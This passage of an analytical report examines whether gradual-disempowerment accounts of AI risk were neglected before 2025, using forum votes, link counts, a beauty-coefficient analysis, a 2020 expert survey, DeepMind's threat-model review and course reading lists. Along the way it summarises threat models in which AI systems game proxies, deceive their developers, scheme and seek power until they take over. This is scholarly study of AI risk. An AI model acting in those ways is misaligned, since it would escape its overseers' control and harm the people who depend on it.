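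Voters who had followed this exchange could put the post first while expecting the story to end in a fairly quick takeover. Others had not followed it and may have understood Part I much as Vox did. niplav, for example, had missed the comments when they appeared and had read the post only about six months before reviewing it.

The post's first place therefore shows strong support for the broad idea that people could lose influence step by step before anyone fights over it. Both parts of the post contain that idea, as does Christiano's own explanation of them, so it is hard to argue that LessWrong's active members undervalued it in early 2021. The vote is much weaker evidence of support for the narrower idea in the 2025 paper, that humans could lose control even though each AI system does what its owner wants. Christiano's post assumes that alignment has failed, and nobody who wrote in its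 favour during the review raised the possibility of losing control without that failure.

### The posts of 2021

Two later posts make a cleaner test, because they are gradual stories without a separate Part II. Christiano's "Another (outer) alignment failure story" and Critch's post on multipolar failure both took part in the review of 2021 posts, which LessWrong held over the winter of 2022–23. According to *Voting Results for the 2021 Review*, 238 people voted, and 149 posts had received the review they needed to qualify. Christiano's story came 18th and Critch's 20th. (The published list starts from zero, so it numbers them 17 and 19.)

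According to *Prizes for the 2021 Review*, the organiser awarded the prizes using a ranking that counted votes from members with over 1,000 karma three times. The top tier paid $800 and the second $600. Both failure stories won $400 each in the third tier, among posts the organiser chose partly by eye because the scores showed no clear gap.

Both posts finished in the top seventh of the list, in a vote with almost three times as many participants, though neither matched the triumph of 2019. They also did well against posts from the other side of the argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known proponent of sudden takeover, took part in several published debates that year. One of them, with Ngo on the difficulty of alignment, came 10th, ahead of both gradual stories. Four others finished between 49th and 107th. A set of comments on Joe Carlsmith's report about power-seeking AI came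 35th. Debates and commentaries are imperfect stand-ins for takeover stories, but readers who found gradual failure uninteresting are unlikely to have produced this order. The votes from the middle years suggest that esteem for gradual stories stayed fairly steady rather than fading after early recognition.

### Karma and the paper of 2025

By September 2025, *What failure looks like* had 437 points on LessWrong and 106 on the Alignment Forum. It had the highest score of any post on the forum's list of nominees for the 2019 review. These totals are impressive, but it is hard to tell when people voted because voting never closes.

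The comments are easier to date. Of the 55 under the post in September 2025, 43 were from roughly its first year, six were from the year that included the review, and six were from later, including one from 2025. Discussion under almost any forum post ends within weeks, so the scarcity of later comments doesn't show that people had forgotten the post. But the comments also don't show a surge of readers returning to Christiano's post after the new paper appeared, as one might expect if the paper had drawn attention to an obscure post.

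Kulveit posted a link to the paper on the EA Forum on 30 January 2025. The post, by Kulveit and colleagues, had 36 points eight days later and later reached 45, less than a third of the 2021 risk survey's score on the same site. Kulveit had copied the post from LessWrong, where much of the discussion took place, and people who had voted there had little reason to vote again, so the modest score doesn't show that the paper was poorly received. It would be misleading to measure the paper's success by a single score when researchers were already debating it at length elsewhere.

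LessWrong's annual review will provide a better comparison, but it has not yet covered posts from 2025. The review of 2024 posts opened on 1 December 2025, according to LessWrong's list of posts from that month. If the site keeps this schedule, members will start nominating 2025 posts in December 2026, and the results should follow early in 2027. Until then, the 2025 paper has no review votes to compare with the first place that Christiano's post won in 2021.

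## Counting links and citations year by year

Christiano's *What failure looks like* came first in LessWrong's review, and links to it show whether people kept using it afterwards. By 27 June 2026, 298 forum posts and comments had linked to it. About 85% of these links date from before 2025, so people were already reading the post before "Gradual Disempowerment" appeared. But new links became much less common after 2022, and it is harder to say why.

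### The yearly record

A hand count of the list of link-backs gives these figures:

| Year | All links | From posts | From comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 (from 17 March) | 35 | 22 | 13 |
| 2020 | 50 | 29 | 21 |
| 2021 | 33 | 25 | 8 |
| 2022 | 63 | 48 | 15 |
| 2023 | 45 | 36 | 9 |
| 2024 | 26 | 11 | 15 |
| 2025 | 31 | 22 | 9 |
| 2026 (to 27 June) | 15 | 11 | 4 |

The counting error is probably small. A separate count of a June 2025 copy of the list matches for every full year except 2022, where it gives 64 links instead of 63.

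The post gathered 35 links in its first nine and a half months, and links per year peaked in 2022. In 2025, the year of the new paper, it received fewer links than in any year from 2019 to 2023. Late recognition should instead have produced few links each year until 2024 and then a sharp rise.

The paper also explains little of the small rise from 26 links in 2024 to 31 in 2025. At least five of the 31 date from January 2025, before Kulveit posted the paper on the 30th. That leaves at most 26 for the next eleven months, about the same rate as in 2024. Only a few of those obviously come from responses to the paper, such as Kulveit's own essay on shell games and a comment under the paper's forum version. The rate has since barely changed, with 17 links from January to 19 June 2025, 14 in the rest of that year and 15 in the first half of 2026.

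The best evidence here for a revival is that links from posts doubled, from 11 in 2024 to 22 in 2025, while links from comments fell. Writing a post takes more effort than writing a comment, so the change might mean people were using Christiano's story more seriously. However, 2024 had unusually few links from posts, and the 2025 total only matches 2019's, when his post was available for less than ten months.

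### Sleeping beauties

Researchers who study citations use the term "sleeping beauty" for a work that people ignore for years and then suddenly start to cite. In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) credit van Raan with introducing the term in 2004. He measured how long a paper slept, how deeply (its average number of citations during those years) and how intensely it woke (its citations over the next four years).

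The method requires someone to decide how few citations count as sleep. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015), which follows van Raan's approach, uses sleeping periods of five and ten years. A paper is in "deep sleep" if it averages at most one citation a year, excluding self-citations. The sleep is "very deep" at half a citation a year, and a paper with no citations is in a "complete coma".

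Christiano's post averaged 45 links a year from 2019 to 2023. A forum link takes much less effort than an academic citation, since anyone can add one to a comment in a few seconds. Even if 20 forum links counted as only one citation, the post would have averaged more than two citations a year, which is too many to qualify as deep sleep.

It is also too early to say that any of the other early texts has woken up. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) counts citations over a five-year awakening period that starts right after the sleep. If Critch and Krueger's 2020 agenda slept for five years, its awakening period would begin in 2025, which fits the idea of late recognition, but would not end until December 2029. The same study found that a publication with few or no citations in its first five years has about a one in a thousand chance of becoming a sleeping beauty.

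### The beauty coefficient

Ke and colleagues thought that fixed thresholds were arbitrary and proposed a single number instead, the beauty coefficient, or B. It compares a paper's actual citations with a straight line on a graph. The line starts at the number of citations the paper received in its first year and ends at its best year. For each year up to the peak, one takes the height of the line, subtracts the actual citations, and divides the result by that year's citations, or by 1 if there were none. B is the sum of the results:

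B = Σ (Lₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ)

Here cₜ is the number of citations in year *t*, Lₜ is the height of the line, and the sum runs from the year of publication to the peak. A paper whose citations grow steadily has a B of zero, because it stays on the line. A paper that gets almost no citations for decades and then many in a short time has a high B, because its citations stay far below the line for years and each shortfall is divided by a small citation count. B can be negative if citations rise quickly at first and then level off before the peak.

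Links to Christiano's post rose from 35 in 2019 to 63 in 2022, so the line climbs by 9.3 links a year:

| Year | Links | Height of line | Shortfall | Shortfall divided by links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 35 | 35.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2020 | 50 | 44.3 | −5.7 | −0.11 |
| 2021 | 33 | 53.7 | 20.7 | 0.63 |
| 2022 | 63 | 63.0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to a B of about 0.5. Other ways of counting give similar values. Scaling the 2019 figure up to a full year gives about 0.7, and counting only links from posts gives about 0.6.

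The most extreme sleeping beauties score thousands of times higher than 0.5. Ke and colleagues calculated B for more than 22 million papers with at least one citation. The highest value, 11,600, belongs to a 1906 chemistry paper by Freundlich on how substances in a solution stick to surfaces, whose citations began rising sharply in 2002. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on principal component analysis, now a standard way of simplifying data, scores 3,978, and the fifteenth-highest score is 2,184. Ke and colleagues found no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, so no particular value of B proves neglect. But the top 1% of papers score about 33 or more, far above 0.5.

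The formula only uses the years up to the peak, so the fall in links after 2022 doesn't affect B. The score would change only if a later year had more than the 63 links of 2022. If the post received 200 links in 2026, for example, its peak would move to that year, the line would run from 35 to 200, and the years 2020 to 2025 would all fall below it. B would still be only about 14. To reach the top 1%, the post would need about 425 links in 2026, and it got 15 in the first half of the year. It would need more than 25,000 to match the paper in fifteenth place.

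B remains low even in this imaginary case because people were already linking to the post every year. If a text had no citations for seven years and 200 in its eighth, its B would be 600. With only 12 citations in the eighth year, its B would be 36, still enough for the top 1%. So B is very sensitive to how much attention a text receives before its peak. If every year has at least one citation, doubling all the counts leaves B unchanged, but if the early years have none, doubling the peak doubles B. Ke and colleagues warned that comparisons between disciplines or between papers of different ages may be unreliable, and comparing forum links with journal citations is even riskier. The low score is good evidence that forum writers did not ignore this post until 2025, but 0.5 is not a precise measure of how the post compares with academic papers.

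The same study gives a formula for the year a paper wakes up, which is the year its citations are furthest from the line. For Christiano's post, the formula gives 2021, but that was only a quiet year before the peak. The formula always produces a year, even for a text whose recognition was never delayed, and Ke and colleagues claimed only that it works well for papers with a strong sleeping-beauty pattern.

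### What the totals hide

Many authors publish the same text on both LessWrong and the EA Forum, and the list counts each copy. Of the 48 posts from 2022, at least nine are second copies, including those of "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined" and a call for students to enter a contest for summaries of AI safety research. In 2025, three of the 22 posts are the same essay about preventing AI systems from copying themselves. One of the 2023 links comes from an Italian translation of an introduction to AI risk by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, and the English original is also on the list. Removing the most obvious copies reduces the 2022 count from 48 posts to 39, which is still the peak, and leaves B at about 0.5.

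There is also a difference between posts and comments that is not visible in the total. Links from posts fell by more than three quarters between 2022 and 2024, while links from comments went from 15 to 9 and back to 15. People were still bringing up Christiano's story in conversation about as often as before, though fewer writers put it in their posts.

Some links come from critics. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, from December 2019, raises three objections to the view that Part I is likely enough to worry about, though its author considered none of them decisive. A post from February 2024 denies in its title that the story describes an existential risk. A critic who writes a whole post has probably thought harder about the story than someone who adds it to a reading list, so these links are good evidence that people paid attention to the story, though not that they accepted it.

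Other links take hardly any thought, such as those in LessWrong's announcement of the 2019 review results, a later post about the prizes, several course syllabuses and a fundraising appeal. Once a post has won a vote and appeared in a syllabus, more people come across it and link to it, partly because others have done so. Researchers call this "cumulative advantage" when it happens to academic papers. This effect could have kept the post's numbers up after interest in its argument began to decline, so the totals may exaggerate how long that interest lasted.

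### Allowing for the growth of the forums

Activity on the EA Forum was stable until the end of 2018, then grew to a peak in late 2022 and fell slightly in the first half of 2023. Links to Christiano's post also peaked in 2022, so some of the peak in links probably reflects a busier forum rather than greater interest in gradual failure.

The post received 35 links in 2019, equivalent to about 44 over a full year, and a record 63 in 2022, which is 43% more. This report has no yearly totals of posts about AI risk, but if their number grew by more than 43% over the same period, the post's share of attention fell even as its link count rose. Growth on that scale seems likely, given how quickly the EA Forum expanded.

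The fall in links after 2022 is harder to explain by changes in how much people wrote. Links dropped by 59% between 2022 and 2024, so the post could have kept its share only if writing about AI risk had also dropped by more than half. That would be very surprising in the two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when far more people were paying attention to AI. Links rose by 19% in 2025, but modest growth in the forums could account for that.

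Adjusting for volume therefore makes steady recognition look less likely. It probably moves the post's strongest years back towards 2019 and 2020 and makes the later decline steeper. This fits the idea that recognition came early and then faded. The evidence that it later revived is much weaker, because links barely recovered in 2025.

### The fall after 2022

Such a decline is normal for a written work. Most papers' yearly citations peak within a few years of publication and then fall quickly. Ke and colleagues estimated that nearly 90% of the papers in their data had already fallen steeply from their peak. Christiano's post peaked in its fourth calendar year and was below half that peak two years later. Many successful papers follow a similar pattern, so the fall by itself doesn't show that researchers lost interest in gradual failure.

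Writers might have stopped linking to the 2019 post because its ideas had become familiar. Writers who expect readers to know about proxies and the slow loss of human control have little reason to cite a source for them. They also had newer gradual stories to link to, including Christiano's own from 2021. In both cases, recognition of the idea could have held steady or even grown while links to the post declined. But people may instead have become more interested in other dangers. All three explanations would produce the same decline, so counting links to one post can't distinguish between them.

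A yearly count of links to a takeover story from 2019 would help explain the decline. If those links also fell by more than half between 2022 and 2024, the decline would look like ordinary ageing. If they held steady, gradual failure probably lost attention relative to takeover in those years, which would give some support to researchers who remember a period of neglect.

### Takeover and technical posts

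The available comparison is less exact. In *2022 (and All Time) Posts by Pingback Count*, LessWrong's staff ranked posts from 2022 by the number of links they had received by December 2023. Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin", a long list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone, had 158 links. Another post, which argues that the easiest path to very powerful AI probably leads to AI takeover, had 83. A technical post analysing "grokking" had 48. In grokking, a neural network first memorises its training examples and then, after much more training, suddenly learns the general rule behind them.

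All three posts appeared in the summer of 2022, so they had about a year and a half to receive links. Christiano's post received 85 in its first 21 months, up to the end of 2020. That is about four links a month, compared with roughly nine for "AGI Ruin", five for the other takeover post and three for the technical one. Since the forums were much busier in 2022 and 2023, these raw rates probably understate how well Christiano's post did.

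Comparing the posts over the same months avoids most of this problem. If the 2022 links to Christiano's post were spread evenly over that year, it received about 76 links from mid-2022 to the end of 2023. The post was then three to four years old, yet writers linked to it almost as often as to a new post on AI takeover and more often than to a popular new technical post, so it is hard to call it neglected. "AGI Ruin" received far more links than any of these posts, but in the rest of the ranking only "Simulators", an essay on how language models work, came close to it, with 127 links.

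This comparison shows how the best-known gradual story fared against well-known takeover stories. Christiano's post was exceptional and the takeover posts were among the most linked of their year, so the figures are little evidence about less famous stories of either kind. It is also unclear whether the ranking includes comments and links from the EA Forum, as the count for Christiano's post does. One reader of *2022 and All Time Posts by Pingback Count* asked about comments. If the ranking leaves some of these links out, the other posts' true totals are higher and Christiano's post did less well against them than it seems.

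Another reader of the ranking joked that his posts would probably disappear from it if his links to his own work were excluded. The compiler offered to add a column without such self-links, but thought they were still meaningful because successful follow-up work reflects well on the original. Counting self-links is reasonable when judging a post's value, but they should not count when judging neglect, which is why van Raan's method removes them. A third reader suggested giving more weight to links from posts that are themselves widely linked. This would reduce the influence of obscure comments, but it would also favour whatever the forum's most prominent writers were discussing.

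### Academic citations

Forum links can't show what economists, political scientists or other outsiders were reading. This is a serious gap because outsiders often wake sleeping beauties. Ke and colleagues found that about 80% of the top 1,000 sleeping beauties had received at least three quarters of their citations from other disciplines. Three of the 15 highest-scoring papers appeared in the journal *Physical Review* but did not rank near the top when the researchers counted only citations from physics journals, so most of their later readers were probably in other fields. Academics elsewhere could likewise have discovered gradual failure in 2025 without adding any links on LessWrong.

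Journal databases, by contrast, miss links between forum posts. The database used for the list of top sleeping beauties covers journal articles and matches references between them. Christiano's post and the hundreds of posts and comments that link to it are not journal articles, so these links don't count as citations. The same problem affects the Lawfare essay and work that exists only as a preprint, an academic paper released without waiting for a journal. Broader search engines such as Google Scholar include many preprints and may list a forum post if academic papers cite it, but they still cover forum discussion poorly.

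This difference in format could create a false impression of late recognition. For several years, the best-known gradual story was a forum post, which many academics would hesitate to cite. In 2025 the argument appeared in a conventional paper, which was then published in the proceedings of a leading conference. Academic citations to gradual failure would probably have risen even if no more researchers took the idea seriously than before. Comparing citation totals for the 2019 post and the 2025 paper would therefore exaggerate any change in opinion.

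A fairer comparison would use the early works that look like academic papers: Critch and Krueger's agenda, Critch and Russell's taxonomy, and Kasirzadeh's article. There appears to be no published year-by-year count of their citations, and we can't tell from a present-day total whether the citations came before or after January 2025. The study of physics papers found that sleeping beauties on the same topic tended to have very similar citation histories, so if the 2025 paper drew attention to the whole idea, citations to these three works should have risen at about the same time.

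An author's later work could start such a rise. Eugene Garfield's 1955 paper proposing an index of scientific citations was rarely cited for almost 50 years, and Ke and colleagues trace its revival to Garfield's later articles, which influential papers in other areas then cited. Something similar could happen here, because Krueger co-wrote both the 2020 agenda and the 2025 paper, which discusses the agenda.

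Researchers can also count how often later works cite two texts together. *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020) adapts the beauty coefficient to such pairs and applies it to 1,196 pairs of papers that people began to cite together only after a long delay. The pairs' scores run from about 34 to 1,679. If most academic papers that cite Christiano's post after January 2025 also cite "Gradual Disempowerment", researchers are probably finding the old story through the new paper. If many cite the post without the new paper, those researchers probably found it some other way.

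## Checking expert opinion, academic papers and policy documents

Links to a post show that people read it, but not whether they believed it. The best early evidence on belief is from August 2020, when three researchers asked AI safety specialists which kinds of catastrophe they found most likely. The specialists gave the gradual half of Christiano's *What failure looks like* about the same probability as the classic takeover scenario. Later evidence is patchier, and some of it conflicts with this result.

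### The survey of August 2020

For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent questions to 135 people, of whom 75 (56%) replied. The recipients were researchers at leading AI safety and governance organisations, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the funder Open Philanthropy, and some independent researchers. This group is close to the community that Krueger later called unreceptive, and is probably a better sample of it than LessWrong voters.

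Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and then say how likely it was that each of five scenarios had been responsible. In three of the five, misaligned AI systems end up with power that people used to have:

- **"Superintelligence"**: a single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of dominating the world, and the future contains very little of what people value.
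- **Part II of "What failure looks like"**: developers accidentally train several AI systems to seek influence. Once these are capable enough they fail catastrophically, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future.
- **Part I of "What failure looks like"**: AI systems pursue easily measured goals instead of the goals people care about, and people permanently lose some influence over the future.

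The remaining two were the deliberate misuse of AI and a war made worse by AI. Respondents could also give a probability to "other scenarios".

The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios, and 20% for other scenarios. Clarke and colleagues published only a range for the five, so the medians for Part I and "Superintelligence" could be identical, or either could be higher by up to 2.5 percentage points. The means were close too, all between 15% and 18%.

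If recognition came late, specialists should have given gradual scenarios clearly lower probabilities than takeover before 2025, but in 2020 they didn't. Part II is hard to classify because it builds up slowly but ends in a sudden breakdown. If it counts as a takeover story, takeover received roughly twice as much total probability as gradual failure, but only because the survey included two versions of takeover. Specialists gave neither version a much higher probability than Part I.

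The specialists disagreed with each other, even though the medians were similar. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. For "Superintelligence", the lower quartile was 5% and the upper quartile 20%. The average distance between an answer and the mean was 9 to 18 points, depending on the scenario. For comparison, Clarke and colleagues calculated that this distance would be about 28 points if respondents had split into six equal camps, each completely certain of a different answer. The median respondent also rated their own confidence at only 2 on a scale from 0 (picking answers at random) to 6 (complete certainty).

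These probabilities all assume that a catastrophe has happened. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post about the full, unpublished version of the survey, gives a median estimate of about 10% for an AI catastrophe of any kind, with answers ranging from 0.1% to 100%. A specialist who gave the median answer to both questions would have put the chance of Part I at a little over 1%, and the chance of the classic takeover at about the same. So the typical respondent took both gradual failure and takeover seriously but thought each unlikely.

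According to the same blog post, people tended slightly to worry most about scenarios close to their own work. Those in government and policy were more concerned about war and misuse, and technical people about AI systems with the wrong goals. The difference was roughly 15% versus 10%, so a different mix of respondents would have changed the results a little, but probably not enough to separate Part I from takeover.

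### What the survey could have missed

Respondents had to exclude a case from Part I if "Superintelligence" or Part II also happened. But Christiano, when pressed, had agreed that a robot takeover would follow Part I, perhaps after about a year. A respondent who agreed with him would have had to count that future under one of the other two scenarios, so the survey probably understates how many specialists expected people to lose influence gradually at first. The wording also biased the results in the other direction, because Part I required people to lose only "some" influence, while Part II required them to lose all of it or die out.

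The survey didn't test the argument Kulveit and his co-authors made in 2025, because its version of Part I depends on AI systems pursuing the wrong goals. A specialist who feared that well-behaved AI systems would leave people with no economic role could only have chosen "other scenarios", which received the highest median of all. Some respondents described in comments what they had in mind. Clarke and colleagues reported that most of these scenarios had no public write-up and that the rest had been studied less than the five on the list. They didn't publish the descriptions, so readers can't tell how many were gradual.

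In a reply to a reader, Clarke said that he and his colleagues had asked survey respondents not to give an estimate for any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. This makes the answers better informed, but it could also hide the neglect of a scenario. If only a dozen people had thought about Part I for an hour, most of them because they found it convincing, its median might still match that of a scenario that all 75 had considered. The published summary doesn't give the number of answers for each scenario, which would have been a useful measure of attention.

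One respondent also remembered being unsure how broadly to define a catastrophe due to AI. The definition technically covered, for example, a nuclear war that a well-aligned AI system would have prevented if anyone had built one in time. Clarke and colleagues accepted the criticism, though they doubted that many people had read the question that way. Any who did would have given more probability to war and less to everything else, including both Part I and takeover, but this would have changed the comparison between those two much less.

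Clarke and colleagues did think that researchers had divided their attention badly. Specialists found the scenarios about equally likely, they wrote, "yet the 'Superintelligence' scenario has received far more scrutiny than the others". This is the best early support for the complaints that Kulveit and Krueger made in 2025, because it comes from people who were not promoting a gradual story of their own and it compares the scrutiny each scenario received with how likely specialists thought it was. However, the less-studied scenarios included war and misuse as well as Christiano's two stories. The imbalance in 2020 was between one old scenario and all the newer ones, most of which had become prominent only in the previous four years or so.

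The gradual story was not obscure either. Clarke and colleagues chose these five scenarios because they had been the most prominent in earlier discussions, and Part I was among them less than a year and a half after Christiano posted it. When Clarke and colleagues published their results in June 2021, they added that the newer failure stories by Critch and Christiano seemed to have been well received.

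Opinion had been moving away from the takeover story. About 69% of respondents said they had lowered their probability for "Superintelligence" since their first year in the field. Clarke and colleagues warned that these respondents had not necessarily come to doubt a sudden takeover, and might have decided that something else was more likely to happen first. Either way, the shift is hard to reconcile with the idea that specialists in 2020 could only imagine catastrophe as an abrupt seizure of power.

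The best-known surveys of AI researchers cannot show whether these opinions later changed. When a reader asked Clarke in September 2022 about similar surveys of other groups, Clarke pointed to surveys of AI experts from 2016 and 2022, but said that they asked about the overall probability of very bad outcomes and not about risk scenarios in detail. Estimates of that overall probability could rise or fall for reasons unrelated to gradual failure. The August 2020 survey also cannot show by itself whether specialists later lost interest in the gradual story, or whether "Gradual Disempowerment" changed their minds.

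### DeepMind's classification of 2022

Two years later, members of the safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried to work out what they agreed on. They published their conclusions in November 2022 as *Clarifying AI X-risk* ("X-risk" means existential risk), along with a longer literature review. The review covers ten "threat models", published or privately circulated accounts of how misaligned AI could lead to an existential catastrophe. Two of the ten come from Christiano's 2019 post, because the team treated its two parts as separate models.

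The team sorted the models by what goes wrong in training and by how this leads to catastrophe. One technical cause is specification gaming, in which developers reward the wrong behaviour during training, so the AI system learns to do something other than what they wanted. The other is goal misgeneralisation, in which the system behaves well in training but competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations. Either cause can lead to catastrophe through misaligned power-seeking, in which an AI system gathers power because power helps with whatever goal it has. Either can also lead there through complicated interactions between multiple systems that people depend on heavily and can't easily stop using.

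Part II was in the largest group, where both technical causes contribute and the catastrophe comes from power-seeking. That group also included Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI and Ajeya Cotra's argument that the easiest path to very powerful AI probably leads to takeover. Part I was in a much smaller group, where specification gaming leads to catastrophe through the interaction of many systems. The only other model in that group was Critch's story of multipolar failure. In the other eight models, the catastrophe came from power-seeking.

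This classification is useful evidence because it treats the gradual half of Christiano's post separately, whereas votes and links apply to the whole post. The DeepMind team had clearly noticed Part I and thought it different enough from Part II to need its own category. But they also wrote that they hadn't analysed the case of multiple systems very much. No model in their collection combined that case with goal misgeneralisation, and they said it would be interesting to see someone fill such gaps in the literature.

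The team then asked which threat model would be the most likely explanation if misaligned AI did cause an existential catastrophe, and they chose a power-seeking story. In this story, developers train a large model using human feedback, and it becomes good at planning towards a goal they didn't intend. The model hides this from them and seeks power, while the people in charge respond inadequately to the warning signs. The team thought Cotra's account was the closest existing one.

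The team chose this story as the most likely, but that gives little indication of how much less likely they considered the others. In a discussion under the post, a reader was surprised that the group had settled on a system that deliberately deceives people, and found Christiano's measurement story much more plausible as the default outcome. The reader argued that training on human approval already rewards actions that mislead people, so there is no need to assume that the AI system plans its deception or wants power. A team member who co-wrote the post, speaking only for themselves, replied that they would give odds of perhaps 20 to 1 in favour of a catastrophe with explicit deception over one without it.

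Those odds aren't exactly a probability for Part I, because its manipulative systems might compute some reason to deceive people. Even so, they suggest that this researcher gave such stories far less weight than the median respondent in 2020. The researcher also had a practical reason for concentrating on explicit deception. If an AI system "knows" that it is doing something its designers didn't intend, researchers can look for ways to extract that knowledge, which is a definite technical problem. A story in which harm comes from an economy of systems pursuing proxies is harder to turn into an experiment.

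The review's scope probably also reduced the number of gradual stories it found. The team covered only the most popular writings in which the main source of risk is technical, and left out those in which people make poor decisions about how to use AI. Many gradual stories rely on competition between firms or states, which doesn't fit clearly into either category. The review included Critch's story, but a broader review might have found more like it.

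A later commenter on *Clarifying AI X-risk*, who still endorsed its categories, often used the path from the two technical causes to power-seeking as a framework in introductory talks about alignment. Newcomers who learned about the risks from such talks would have heard mainly about power-seeking. The gradual story could plausibly have lost attention this way without anyone rejecting it, although we can't conclude from one small group at one company that the whole field moved in this direction.

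### Courses and reading lists

One widely used course did assign Christiano's post to newcomers. AGI Safety Fundamentals is an online introduction to the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. An effective altruism group in Cambridge ran it, and Richard Ngo designed the curriculum. In October 2021 the organisers said the latest cohort had around 150 participants, more than the 88 people who voted in LessWrong's review of 2019 posts. *What failure looks like* was core reading in the third week, which covered threat models. *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, Ngo's updated version from shortly before the February 2023 course, still lists it as core reading for that week.

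This syllabus gave the gradual story at least as much attention as takeover. In both versions, students read all of Christiano's post but only six pages of a 2012 paper by Muehlhauser and Salamon on an "intelligence explosion", in which AI progress suddenly speeds up. The later version introduces Christiano's two stories as ways catastrophe might arrive *before* such an explosion. If researchers had largely passed over the gradual stories until 2025, we would not expect the best known of them to be required reading in 2021.

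*Technical AI Safety Reading List*, an undated adaptation of the Cambridge syllabus, went further by requiring Critch's story of multipolar failure as well as Christiano's post. Critch's story dates from 2021, so the list can't be older than that. Its final week also required the Lawfare essay in which Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed the structural perspective. A student who completed the list would have read three of the early texts on gradual or structural failure, probably years before the 2025 paper gave them a common name.

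It is less certain what these students learned from Christiano's post. Ngo introduced Part I as a problem of outer misalignment, or training on the wrong objective, and Part II as a problem of inner misalignment, in which an AI system learns a different goal from the one its developers trained it on. This reading is fair, but it presents Part I, the gradual half, as an example of a technical failure. The adapted list's exercise on the post is about Part II. It compares influence-seeking AI systems with profit-seeking companies, and students have to explain what stops companies from behaving catastrophically.

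Later lists give the post a less prominent place. *MATS AI Safety Strategy Curriculum*, published in March 2024 for a programme that trains new AI safety researchers, lists it as optional. The post appears under a question about what makes AI systems more dangerous than malicious people, next to a chapter of Bostrom's book on superintelligence. Redwood Research's *AI Futurism Reading List*, which dates from 2025 or later, recommends the post among readings on "scheming", where AI systems pretend to cooperate while pursuing goals of their own. One discussion question in that part is how scheming AIs might take over.

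In both lists, Christiano's post helps explain hostile or deceptive AI, which fits Part II well but Part I badly. Continued use of the post in syllabuses or forum links therefore doesn't always mean continued interest in gradual failure.

A recent course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) shows "Gradual Disempowerment" replacing Christiano's 2019 post. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) is an eight-week reading group run by a student AI safety organisation at MIT. The overview for *Week 4*, on threat models, mentions gradual human disempowerment and the concentration of power as structural risks. "Gradual Disempowerment" is a recommended reading that week, and Kasirzadeh's paper on decisive and accumulative risk is a further reading. Christiano's post isn't on that week's list, though Part I of it would fit just as well in the course's week on outer alignment.

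Neither text on gradual failure is among the week's five core readings, which include an article and a video explaining why AI systems with almost any goal might seek power, and a general overview of catastrophic risks. So the course covers gradual failure by name, but students who read only the core list might still learn more about power-seeking. On the 2021 Cambridge syllabus, the gradual story was part of a core reading. Two courses with different organisers can't establish a trend, but these two don't show gradual failure moving from a marginal topic to a central one after 2025.

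### How academic and governance writers used the stories

A reference to an early story can mean several things. The following scheme separates them by how much work the story does in the later text:

1. **Passing citation**: the writer names or links to the story without explaining it.
2. **Description**: the writer explains what happens in it.
3. **Endorsement**: the writer argues that it is likely, or likely enough to worry about.
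4. **Use in a recommendation**: the writer proposes research, policy or spending because of it.

A text can belong to more than one category. Clarke and colleagues, for example, described both of Christiano's stories and used them to recommend further research, without endorsing either. It also matters whether a writer cites an early story, because people can reach the idea independently. An argument for gradual failure that doesn't cite one is evidence that its author accepts the idea, but not that the author had heard of Christiano.

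Zwetsloot and Dafoe's essay is the clearest case of independence, because it appeared before Christiano's post. Dafoe posted a longer essay, "AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact", on the EA Forum in September 2020. It links to *What failure looks like*, so it cites the post at least in passing. But Dafoe had already written about structural causes, so the link doesn't show that he got the idea from Christiano. This second essay had considerable reach, since Ngo made it a core reading for the governance week of the 2021 course.

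Other writing on governance also linked to the post, including a January 2022 overview of AI governance work by "longtermists" (people who give great weight to the distant future), a July 2022 survey of AI's potential long-term impacts, and a June 2023 summary of current governance work. These links show that people who wrote about policy for effective altruists knew the post throughout the middle years. But the links all come from the EA Forum, so they are poor evidence that the post reached officials or academics elsewhere.

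Astral Codex Ten's article on the survey brought the stories to a more general audience, and it counts as a description. It renames Part I "Goodharting ourselves to death", after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people make it their target. It compares the result to a king whose kingdom is falling apart while flattering courtiers tell him that everything is fine. The article doesn't endorse the story. Its author had expected war and misuse to rank above the more speculative scenarios, and was surprised that specialists ranked them all about equally.

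Ngo's essay "The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective", posted in August 2022, also links to *What failure looks like*. Ngo himself argues that training could produce AI systems that act deceptively, learn unintended goals and seek power to pursue them. DeepMind's team put the essay in the same group as Part II. It later became a conference paper, so Christiano's concerns did reach the academic literature, but mainly the half about power-seeking. The link therefore should not count as support for gradual failure.

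*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) objects that many scenarios in existential risk research assume AI at or above human level. It argues that the discussion should also include less powerful systems, including those in use at the time, and draws on research about the fairness, accountability and transparency of current AI. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis also starts from present-day harms. Both belong to a tradition that can lead to the idea of gradual failure without relying on Christiano's concern about training AI systems on measurable goals.

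This second tradition makes it harder to measure recognition among academics. Someone who only searched for citations of Christiano would miss writers who came to the subject through the harms of current AI, and might conclude that academics ignored gradual failure for longer than they did. But counting every paper on these harms would exaggerate recognition, because most of them don't threaten humanity's control over its future. A paper should count only if it argues that the harms could add up to a permanent loss of influence or an irrecoverable collapse.

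Government reports need the same care, because officials could warn against leaving too many decisions to machines after bad experiences with automated public services, without considering existential risk. Such a warning would count as independent acceptance of gradual failure only if the report described a loss of control that people might be unable to reverse. A footnote citing Christiano's post would show that someone in the department had read it, but if the report recommended only tests for deceptive AI systems, the post's account of gradual failure would have had no visible effect on policy.

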